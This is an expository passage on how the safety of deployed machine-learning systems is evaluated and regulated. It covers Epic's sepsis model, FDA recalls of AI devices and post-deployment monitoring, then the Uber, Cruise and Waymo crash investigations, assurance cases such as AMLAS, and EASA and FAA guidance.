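Hospitals have no equivalent of the federal crash file, so most of what is known about how medical predictors perform in service comes from hospitals that did their own checks. The best-known case is a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital records software. It warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had installed it before outsiders published much about its accuracy.

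In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospital stays. They measured the AUC, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis even though it raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays.

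*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that results at other hospitals ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. Part of the difficulty in evaluating the model is deciding what counts as a correct prediction. The model updates its score throughout a stay, and many evaluations use each patient's highest score, so a warning that arrives after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can count as a success. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* found that Epic's models, not just the one for sepsis, generally performed worse in outside tests than in the company's own figures.

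Epic has since released a second version of its sepsis model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a clear improvement, but most alerts can still be false. If 5 percent of patients develop sepsis, and a model catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 10 percent of the others, it raises 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones per 1,000 patients. The study found many false alerts and large differences between hospitals, so it recommends that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

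### Recalls of medical devices

The FDA's recall database covers far more products, but in much less detail. Most devices that use AI reach the US market through a route called 510(k), which requires a manufacturer to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but doesn't require a trial on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that manufacturers had reported clinical performance studies for half of the devices at the time of approval, and that a quarter explicitly had none. Only 2 percent of the studies were randomised trials. Another paper's title reports how few devices were tested on patient outcomes: *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*.

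*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) matched every cleared AI-enabled device with the recall database in November 2024. Of about 950 devices, 60 accounted for 182 recalls, and 43 percent of those recalls came within a year of clearance. Most of the recalled devices reached the market without clinical validation. A 2026 cohort study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, likewise found that missing information on clinical studies was among the strongest predictors of a recall.

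The data don't establish that validation prevents recalls. Companies that skip clinical studies may differ in other ways, such as how fast they bring out products. A recall also requires someone to notice a fault, so a closely monitored device may have more recalls than a neglected one. Many recalls only correct a device, and the cohort study found few withdrawals from the market. The database also has no measure of use comparable to miles driven, so it doesn't show whether software with ten recalls has read ten million scans or a thousand.

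### Monitoring after deployment

Hospitals and companies can track four kinds of quantity while a system is in use.

| Quantity | Example | Typical delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of scans from a new type of scanner | None | A change in what the inputs mean |
| Outputs | Share of patients who trigger an alert | None | More misses balanced by more false alarms |
| Users' responses | Share of alerts that doctors dismiss | Hours | Errors that the users also make |
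| Outcomes | Tumours that the system missed | Months or years | Patients whom nobody followed up |

When outcomes accumulate quickly, a control chart can detect a change in their rate. One such chart, CUSUM, keeps a running total. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and averages 2.7 injury crashes a week, roughly Waymo's rate. Each week an analyst adds the number of new crashes to the total and subtracts 4, resetting the total to zero if it becomes negative. An alarm sounds when the total reaches 6. If the crash rate stays the same, a false alarm will sound about once every six or seven years. If the rate doubles, the alarm will sound after about five weeks on average, by which time about 13 extra injury crashes will have occurred. The same chart would be of little use for serious-injury crashes, which at Waymo's rate occur only about once every 23 weeks.

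The simplest mistake with late outcomes is to count recent cases too early. If doctors take a year to discover most missed tumours, last month's scans will always seem to have very few misses. A fair comparison has to use patients all followed for the same length of time, so it describes the system as it was a year ago. To get an earlier estimate, a hospital can ask experts to review a small random sample of new scans. If the model is calibrated, the hospital can also estimate the model's accuracy from its average confidence. But distribution shift can upset the calibration as well as the accuracy, so this estimate is least reliable after a shift, when the hospital most needs it.

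Tracking inputs and outputs avoids the delay. If 10 percent of 1,000 patients a week normally trigger an alert, a rise to 14 percent is about four standard deviations and will be obvious within a week. The rise could mean either that the model has got worse or that the patients have got sicker. Medical predictors also affect the outcomes used to judge them. If an alert leads a doctor to give antibiotics early and the patient never develops sepsis, the records will show a false alarm.

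The published evidence on monitoring is better for detecting changes than for preventing harm. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues described in 2021 how the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients. It did so before anyone had completed a study of the model's accuracy. In 2024, Ali Kore and colleagues tested three ways of detecting drift in chest X-rays, using the arrival of COVID-19 as a natural experiment. They concluded that tracking a model's accuracy alone is a poor way to notice that its inputs have changed, and that detection depends heavily on the number of images. Neither example shows that monitoring made patients safer, which would require comparing hospitals that monitor their models with similar ones that don't.

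### Too late for a first approval

A service record samples the operational profile directly for the places and period it covers, whereas testers have to guess it. In a self-driving car's record, the pedestrians are real and respond to the car. The harm is also real, so nobody has to estimate whether a near miss in a simulator would have hurt someone. Records can also include failures that no one thought to test. Only a service record can show how a warning system affects patients, because the effect depends on whether tired staff still respond to the twentieth alert of the day.

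When a regulator first has to decide whether to allow a system, there is no service record, so the first stage of deployment has to be justified by proofs, simulations and track tests. In Phoenix, where human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles by Waymo's estimate, a new fleet would need to drive about 1.5 million miles without an injury crash to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its rate is lower. According to Teoh and colleagues, Waymo drove 74,000 miles there without a driver in 2020, the year it opened the service to the public. An average human driver would have had a 13 percent chance of an injury crash over that distance, so a first year without one would have been almost no evidence that Waymo's rate was lower. A company can expand in stages and use each stage's record to justify the next, but it has to assume that the new city and the new software resemble the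 old ones.

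## What accident investigations reveal about testing

Accident investigators can often explain why a particular automated car crashed, because the car records in detail what its sensors detected and what its software decided. A crash rate such as Waymo's does not provide that explanation. Each investigation report describes a failure that every earlier check missed, so it can also help identify the check that should have detected it.

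### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 45 mph, and an operator sat behind the wheel to intervene in emergencies. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

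| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
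| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary and partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; the software suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; an alarm sounds and the car plans to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman about 350 feet away, which was early enough. But whenever her label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It projected vehicles and bicycles along their lane and treated unknown objects as stationary, so it never predicted that she would cross. Even the correct label might not have been enough, because the software did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road outside a crosswalk. It could predict a crossing from someone's movement only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

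The one-second suppression was meant to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and it applied when avoiding a collision would take more than 7 metres per second squared of braking. If that much braking could no longer prevent the collision after the second, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact. The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from the woman when the suppression began. Braking at 7 metres per second squared from then would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph. But the software limited how quickly braking could build up, and within that limit the car would still have hit her at 30 mph or more.

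Uber relied on the operator to brake instead, but the software did not alert her when the suppression began. She was streaming a video on her phone and looked down for five of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Uber filmed its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings, although it had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the previous year. It had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash.

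Volvo's emergency braking could have been a further safeguard, but Uber had disabled it, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British test organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and Uber could have run a similar test before the crash. In Thatcham's test, a standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a lot before hitting it.

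Uber also knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Its operators routinely encountered such pedestrians and trained with dummies that crossed this way, but the company had not prepared its software for them. Conventional safety engineering requires tracing each known hazard to a software requirement, which would have revealed the omission without any test.

Uber's test mileage could not have revealed the problem so easily. Its cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles. Driving that far without a death supports only a claim of fewer than one death per 187,000 miles, while human drivers have about one per 92 million. Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. This shows that the new software could handle a crash its engineers had already studied,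 but it is weak evidence about other crashes.

### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Fortune, 2024). She survived with severe injuries.

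Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent concluded that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other car before they collided, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. But the Cruise car then classified its own collision with her as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the software made this decision because it was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the car had hit her, and where the car itself was.

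Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, because another vehicle may hit a car that stays in its lane. Suppose staying in the lane leads to a serious injury in one case in 1,000, and pulling over always causes one if someone is under the car but is otherwise harmless. Pulling over is then safer only if the chance that someone is under the car is below one in 1,000. The chance may well be that low for side impacts in general, but it was not that low seconds after the car had tracked a pedestrian being hit nearby. A rule that depends only on the type of collision ignores this information.

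Ordinary tests could easily have missed the problem. If testers stage a side impact and the software classifies it correctly, the car pulls over as required. If they stage a frontal collision with a pedestrian and the software classifies that correctly, the car stops. Both rules pass their tests, because the danger arises only when the software applies one of them in the wrong situation. Testers can look for such cases by fault injection, which means deliberately feeding the software false information. With five types of collision, there are 25 combinations of true and reported type, and the reported type is correct in only five. A simulator can run all 25 with little effort.

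A contract for the pull-over manoeuvre could also have revealed the gap. The manoeuvre is safe only if nobody is under the car, so engineers would have had to ask which component guarantees that. If none does, the safer rule is for the car to stay where it is until a person has checked underneath.

The evidence about Cruise is weaker than the evidence about Uber. Koopman (2024), who analysed the crash from the published reports, notes that Exponent's report is redacted. It appeared with a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on Cruise's dealings with regulators, some of whom Cruise had not initially told about the dragging. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients include Cruise and General Motors, and that its report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors'. The NTSB also depended on Uber for data, but it could compare some of the data with records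 from Volvo's control modules.

### Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation called *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) after media reports of an incident in Atlanta. NHTSA said a driverless Waymo had come out of a side street, passed in front of the bus near children getting off, and turned left around it. In Austin, the school district counted 19 violations by 20 November. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that in one of these, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

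Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts other road users' behavior. After that change, the software could determine that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make the car drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

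Part of this requirement is easy to write down. Once the car has stopped for a school bus, its speed must stay at zero until the lights are off and the stop arm is folded in. A proof tool could in principle check that the planning software follows this rule whenever it receives correct information about the bus. Developers could also have run the old and new versions on the same recorded bus encounters and compared the results. Each run has to continue until the bus's signals are off, because a run that ends when the car stops would count as a pass even if the car would have moved again too soon.

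Waymo's monitoring found the fault. The first known incident occurred on 22 September, about a week after Waymo released the software widely. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo decided on 30 October to send out a fix, which reached every affected car between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of no collisions linked to the fault, but it knew of 12 citations, the last from 14 November. The recall in December covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the fix.

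### Whether the fix worked

The violations continued after the update. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more in Austin by late January 2026. If the first 19 occurred over 13 school weeks and these four over six, the weekly rate roughly halved. But even if the rate had not changed, there would be about a 10% chance of four or fewer of the 23 falling in the later period.

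At least one later violation happened differently, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

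The recall filing describes a planning fault, but this question suggests that the car also had trouble interpreting the bus's signals. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the school district had reviewed the collection of data on "various light patterns and conditions" in December. The update may therefore have corrected the fault named in the recall without achieving the recall's purpose. Fault injection would help here too, since testers can have the remote worker deliberately give a wrong answer.

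*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025. If any happened before the August release, the fault described in the recall filing cannot explain those either.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the software fix was adequate. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. A majority of incidents after the update does not show whether the fix helped, because that period is much longer than the one before it. If the count covered two school months before the update was complete and eight after it, 60 percent of incidents coming afterwards would mean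 the monthly rate fell by more than 60 percent, while 90 percent would mean it more than doubled. The total is withheld from the public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The query is not a finding against Waymo. The NTSB had not announced a probable cause either. When it began its investigation in January 2026, it expected to need 12 to 14 months.

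### The three cases compared

The table separates the kinds of fault from the methods that could have exposed them.

| | Uber | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Never labelled the woman as a pedestrian | Mistook the type of collision and lost track of the woman | Possibly unsure about bus signals |
| Requirement | No goal of crossing away from a crosswalk; no hard braking to soften a crash | Pull over without ruling out a trapped person | Clearing the way could take priority over staying stopped |
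| Interaction of parts | Each new label erased the tracking history | A wrong label triggered the pull-over | A new prediction method triggered an old feature; a remote worker's wrong answer released the car |
| Organisation | Weak supervision; Volvo's braking disabled | Incomplete early reports to some regulators | Service continued at school times despite the district's request to pause |
| Proof | Yes, for the braking rules | Yes, if the specification included a trapped person | Yes, for planning, given correct information about the bus |
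| Simulated test | Yes | Yes, with a false collision label | Yes, if the run lasted long enough |
| Track test | Yes, with a dummy and a bicycle | Possibly, but hard to stage | Yes, with a real bus |
| Monitoring | Yes, of operators and of pedestrians crossing | Unlikely, because the event is so rare | Yes, but only after release |

In the first two cases, a more accurate neural network might have prevented the deaths and injuries, but rules about how to respond made a perception error much more dangerous. Testing the network alone would not have revealed the effect of those rules. Three well-known cases cannot show how common this pattern is, because investigators choose cases for their severity or the public concern they cause.

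### What case reports can show

A single case can refute a claim that something cannot happen, and it can reveal a mechanism that testers then look for elsewhere. It cannot provide a failure rate, which also requires the number of times the failure could have occurred. Waymo says that its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week across the country and that human drivers in Austin used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers would require knowing how many times each encountered a stopped school bus in Austin.

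Hindsight also makes a missed test look more obvious than it was. Suppose testers can think of 10,000 unusual situations and have time to test 1,000. If an accident occurs in one of the 10,000 at random, there is a 90 percent chance that they had not tested it, even if they chose sensibly. A fairer standard is whether the developers had already identified the hazard. Uber had, since it trained its operators for it. Cruise would have found it harder to foresee that another car would throw a pedestrian under its vehicle, but its engineers could have listed the more general hazard of a person trapped after a collision.

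Judgements about what would have prevented an accident also depend on models. Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors. After a Waymo vehicle hit a child at under 6 mph in Santa Monica in January 2026, the company said its own model showed that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

Near misses could warn of dangers before anyone is hurt, but companies seldom publish them. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit the Uber car. Those incidents gave little warning of the danger to pedestrians, but a record of every hard stop or operator intervention for someone crossing the road might have. The Austin violations became public without a collision largely because the school buses carry cameras. When a driverless car passes too close to a pedestrian on an empty street,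 the company may have the only recording.

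## How regulators and engineers combine the evidence

A regulator has to approve or reject a whole system, but each kind of evidence covers only part of it. Engineers combine the evidence in an assurance case, which contains a claim about the system, the evidence for it, an argument that the evidence is sufficient, and the assumptions behind the argument. They split a broad claim into sub-claims until a proof, a test or a record can support each one. Britain made such cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas platforms after a fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Britain also uses them for railways, nuclear plants and military aircraft.

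### An obstacle detector for a delivery drone

In *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, a presentation for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Waller lists obstacle detection on drone delivery pads among the uses of AI in aviation. Suppose a drone descends onto a pad only if a camera network reports that nobody is there. As a backup, a laser measures the height of whatever is below. If anything stands more than 30 centimetres above the pad, a simple controller stops the descent and makes the drone climb. The developer wants to claim that the drone hits someone in fewer than one delivery in 10 million.

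| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The network misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 people on the pad | 2,995 independent approaches to occupied pads without a miss | The pads, people and weather in the tests resemble those in service |
| Once the laser detects someone, the drone stops above them | Proof that the drone stops within 2 metres | It slows at 2 m/s² even when fully loaded, and nobody steps under it during the last 2 metres |
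| The laser misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the people whom the network misses | 299 scenario tests in which the network fails and the laser does not | The failures that testers find resemble those in service |
| These figures stay true, and someone is on the pad in at most 1 delivery in 100 | Monitoring of every delivery | Staff review each stopped descent |

The proof uses the stopping-distance formula for a fallback. At 2 metres per second, with a delay of 0.5 seconds, the drone needs 0.5 × 2 + 2²/(2 × 2) = 2 metres. The overall risk is then at most

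1/100 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

The last factor concerns only people the network has already missed, because fog could make both sensors fail at once. Waiting for such misses to occur naturally would take about 300,000 approaches to occupied pads, so testers search for situations that make the network fail and check the laser in each one.

The laser also helps with monitoring. When it stops a descent onto a pad that the network called clear, the network may have missed something. At the claimed rates, such stops happen about once in 100,000 deliveries. A company making a million deliveries a year should expect about ten, and 30 would be strong evidence that one of the figures is wrong.

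### AMLAS

In 2021, Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a widely used method for building the part of a safety case that covers the learned component. The method has six stages. In each stage, engineers produce specified documents and fill in a template for one part of the argument.

1. Scoping. Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements the learned component has to meet, and in what environment. The drone's camera network has to report anyone on the pad before the descent begins.
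2. Requirements. They turn this into requirements on the model. Some concern performance, such as missing fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. Others concern robustness, such as doing so at dusk and from every direction of approach.
3. Data. They write requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and justify any gaps. Photographs taken from the ground would fail on relevance. They also keep separate data for development, for the developers' own tests and for verification.
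4. Learning. Developers train candidate models, choose between them using their own test data, and record the reasons for their choices.
5. Verification. People who are sufficiently independent of the developers check the chosen model against each requirement, using data that the developers have not seen. They can use tests, formal proof or both.
6. Deployment. Engineers install the model, test it as part of the whole system, and plan how the system will detect and tolerate its errors.

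When engineers find a problem at one stage, they go back to an earlier one. If the network misses people under umbrellas, for example, they may need new images, a new requirement, or both. AMLAS is a good guide to which claims need support, but it doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate or how many tests to run, so two teams could follow it and reach very different levels of safety.

### Confirmation bias and false precision

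In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had finished its safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have caught the design flaws behind the fire. The people who prepared the 2005 safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years.

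Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that writing a safety case encourages engineers to look for evidence that the system is safe and give too little weight to other evidence. She would rather have them try to show that the system is unsafe.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases". Other defenders have engineers list defeaters, which are reasons why a sub-claim might be false, and answer each one as part of the argument. One easily overlooked defeater in the drone's case is that the laser ignores anything less than 30 centimetres above the pad, and a person lying down may be no higher than that. None of the 299 scenario tests would reveal this if everyone in them was standing. An independent reviewer is more likely to raise it, though few studies have measured how much such reviews help.

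A second criticism is that the calculated confidence in a whole case depends on how the doubts are related and how engineers divide the argument. Suppose a case has 20 sub-claims, all of which must be true, and engineers are 95 percent confident in each. If the doubts are independent, confidence in the whole case is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent. If every doubt has the same cause, such as a wrong operational profile, it is 95 percent. If no two sub-claims can be false together, it is zero, because the 20 separate 5 percent chances of error add up to 100 percent. If the engineers had divided the same evidence into five sub-claims and were again 95 percent confident in each, multiplying would give 77 percent.

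Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and showed that they can give implausible results. They recommended against relying on the methods until someone had validated them. Defenders can answer that a reviewer who avoids numbers still has to combine the doubts somehow, and that a calculation at least exposes the assumptions. This reply is convincing for the two statistical bounds in the drone's case. Each has 95 percent confidence, so the confidence that both hold is at least 90 percent, even if they are related. The reply is less convincing when the number is a subjective estimate, such as a judgment that a list of hazards is 95 percent complete.

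### EASA's learning assurance

Aviation regulators usually give applicants a list of objectives, so the rules already contain much of the safety argument. The objectives for conventional software rely on tracing requirements to code. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA wanted to shift the emphasis to the data and the learning process, and that it saw guaranteeing adequate performance on unseen data as the main challenge. EASA called this approach learning assurance.

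Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, with requirements descending on one side and tests ascending on the other. EASA adds a second V to make a W. Developers first manage the data, train the model and verify it. They then implement the model on the aircraft's computer and verify it again, partly because deployment can change its behavior, for example through rounding.

EASA's guidance of March 2024 has numbered objectives for each step. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, explains the main objectives from the point of view of the aircraft industry, where all three work. Applicants must define quality requirements for their data, including completeness, accuracy and correct labelling, and verify that the data meet them. They must also record how they produced each version of a model, from the raw data onwards.

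On generalisation, one objective calls for a quantified bound on how the model performs on new data. A classical result shows how hard this is to obtain from training data alone. If training selects one of *M* possible networks using *n* independent examples, then with probability 1 − δ its true error rate is at most

training error + √((ln *M* + ln(1/δ))/(2*n*))

A network with a million weights of 8 bits each is one of 2⁸'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible networks, so ln *M* is about 5.5 million. With 100,000 training images, the second term is about 5.3, which gives a useless limit of 530 percent on the error rate. Reducing the term to 1 percent would take about 28 billion images. Newer theory gives tighter bounds, but they are rarely tight enough for a safety requirement. Testing needs far fewer images. If a network of any size makes no errors on 299 independent test images, these support a limit of 1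 percent at 95 percent confidence. Applicants will therefore probably meet this objective with test data not used for training.

Formal methods are optional. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe them as one of several emerging techniques that EASA is exploring as acceptable evidence, along with run-time monitors and automated test generation. EASA also managed a two-year research project, MLEAP, to find practical ways of meeting its objectives. EASA says the project was carried out by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the company Numalis.

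The strictest limit is on which functions learned software may perform. Aviation assigns software a level from A, for functions whose failure could cause a catastrophe, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially refuse learned components at levels A and B, and at lower levels will accept only those trained offline on labelled examples. This excludes any component whose failure could bring down an airliner, however strong the evidence for it. That seems a reasonable starting point, because testing can establish little about failure rates of one in a billion hours.

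### The proposed rules and the new concept paper

EASA published its first proposed rules on AI on 10 November 2025. They cover Level 1 systems, which assist people, and Level 2 systems, which act under a person's oversight. Unmanned Airspace reports that the rules apply to supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that training, validation and test data must be traceable, independent of each other and representative of the conditions of use. Developers must verify performance and robustness before approval and monitor both in service. The system may not keep learning during operation, so a new model must go through a documented change process. EASA does not mention formal proof in this account.

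The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. Taken literally, the objection to black boxes would exclude nearly every neural network that processes camera images. EASA instead asks for explanations suited to each user, so a pilot and an accident investigator would receive different information.

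Comments on EASA's first proposal closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

EASA released a further concept paper, Proposed Issue 03, in June 2026. It extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, and to symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit rules and facts. It also covers Level 3 systems, whose human user may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). The comment period ended on 12 August.

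The blog post *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026) summarises the paper's opening chapters. The data requirements now extend to the scenarios in which a reinforcement learner trains and to the knowledge that a symbolic system uses. Those scenarios usually come from a simulator, so the evidence must cover the simulator's credibility. Developers must still show that a system generalises to situations absent from its training. EASA accepts that nobody can verify every behaviour of such systems, and relies on a precise description of the operational domain instead of tracing behaviour to requirements.

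The paper also proposes credit for a "net safety benefit". If a system demonstrably makes flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one, though never for the most catastrophic failures. This could help a system that warns private pilots of aircraft they would otherwise not see. But the benefit is hard to measure before anyone uses the system, especially if pilots look out of the window less once they have it. Shadow operation, in which the system runs but nobody acts on its output, can provide data but cannot reveal such changes in behaviour.

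### The FAA, and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) starts from individual products. An applicant proposes a learned function and agrees with the FAA on the evidence in a document called an issue paper. In the FAA's first notable case, Collins Aerospace used a compact neural network to recommend cruising altitudes. The function is at level D, one of the least critical levels, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins submitted test results and descriptions of the network, its operational domain, its data and its training process. The agreed evidence applies to several types of equipment approval. This account comes from Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins.

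The FAA has told industry that it wants evidence about the finished model. Applicants should state requirements for the model's precision, expected error, confidence, sensitivity to small input changes, and behaviour inside and outside its operational domain. They should then show that the deployed system meets these requirements, and their data must cover all valid inputs. For a small network, a proof tool could supply the sensitivity figure. Like EASA, the FAA will begin with models that do not change in service.

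| | Data | Generalisation | Formal methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's 2024 guidance | Complete, accurate, correctly labelled and traceable | A quantified bound | Under study as acceptable evidence |
| EASA's 2025 proposal | Representative, traceable and independent data sets | Verified performance, then monitoring | Not mentioned in EASA's account to Halldale |
| EASA's 2026 concept paper | Also covers training scenarios and stored knowledge | Evidence from situations outside training | No expectation of verifying every behaviour |
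| FAA | Coverage of all valid inputs | Expected error and confidence for the deployed model | No particular method, but sensitivity must be known |

A joint industry committee is writing a standard that both regulators could accept, known as ARP6983 at SAE International and ED-324 at EUROCAE, the European body for aviation equipment standards. It follows the W-shaped process and draws on AMLAS. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA worries that the standard emphasises the development process over the finished product. EASA worries that it will arrive too late to support EASA's rules.

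The standard is late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's committee slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a target date of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the document as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

Approvals have also taken longer than expected. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first from EASA by the end of 2025. Guillaume Soudain, EASA's AI programme manager, later said that an AI system for detecting other aircraft might be certified early in 2026, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*. In September 2026, EASA (2026) described its AI work to Asian and Pacific regulators without mentioning such an approval. But the paper lists guidance, rules and research, not individual products, so EASA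 may still have certified the system.

### Cars, medical devices and general standards

The main safety standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, assumes that engineers can predict how software behaves. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements it for learned components. According to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026), carmakers have to define the operational domain and show that the car enforces the domain's limits while driving. The safety argument also has to include the origin and quality of the training data and evidence of safe behaviour across representative conditions.

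UL 4600, a US standard from 2020, covers self-driving products as a whole and requires an assurance case and an independent assessment. The case has to address the standard's long lists of hazards and mistakes. The standard does not prescribe particular tests or a maximum crash rate, so a company can choose its own evidence but has to defend the choice.

Medical regulators have gone further in allowing a model to change. In the US, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will retrain and test the model, and assesses the risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, it could retrain an imaging system for new scanners. The quality of the planned test is particularly important because the FDA will not review each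 result before the new version is used on patients. Reusing the same test images for every update would gradually weaken the evidence, just as tuning a car to fixed scenarios does.

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published an outline for a standard on testing, evaluation, verification and validation of AI. ISO/IEC 42119-3, also in development, will give guidance on verifying and validating AI systems, including with formal methods and simulation. Both could reduce the confusion over terms, but they apply to every kind of AI, so they are unlikely to set acceptable failure rates for a particular application such as a braking system.

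The EU's AI Act adds legal duties for high-risk systems. An amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). For aircraft, the duties will take effect through aviation law, so EASA is writing its own rules.

### When the evidence conflicts

A single counterexample refutes the claim that a drone always stops within 2 metres, but a claim about how often it does so allows some failures, so engineers have to weigh each new failure against the rest of the record.

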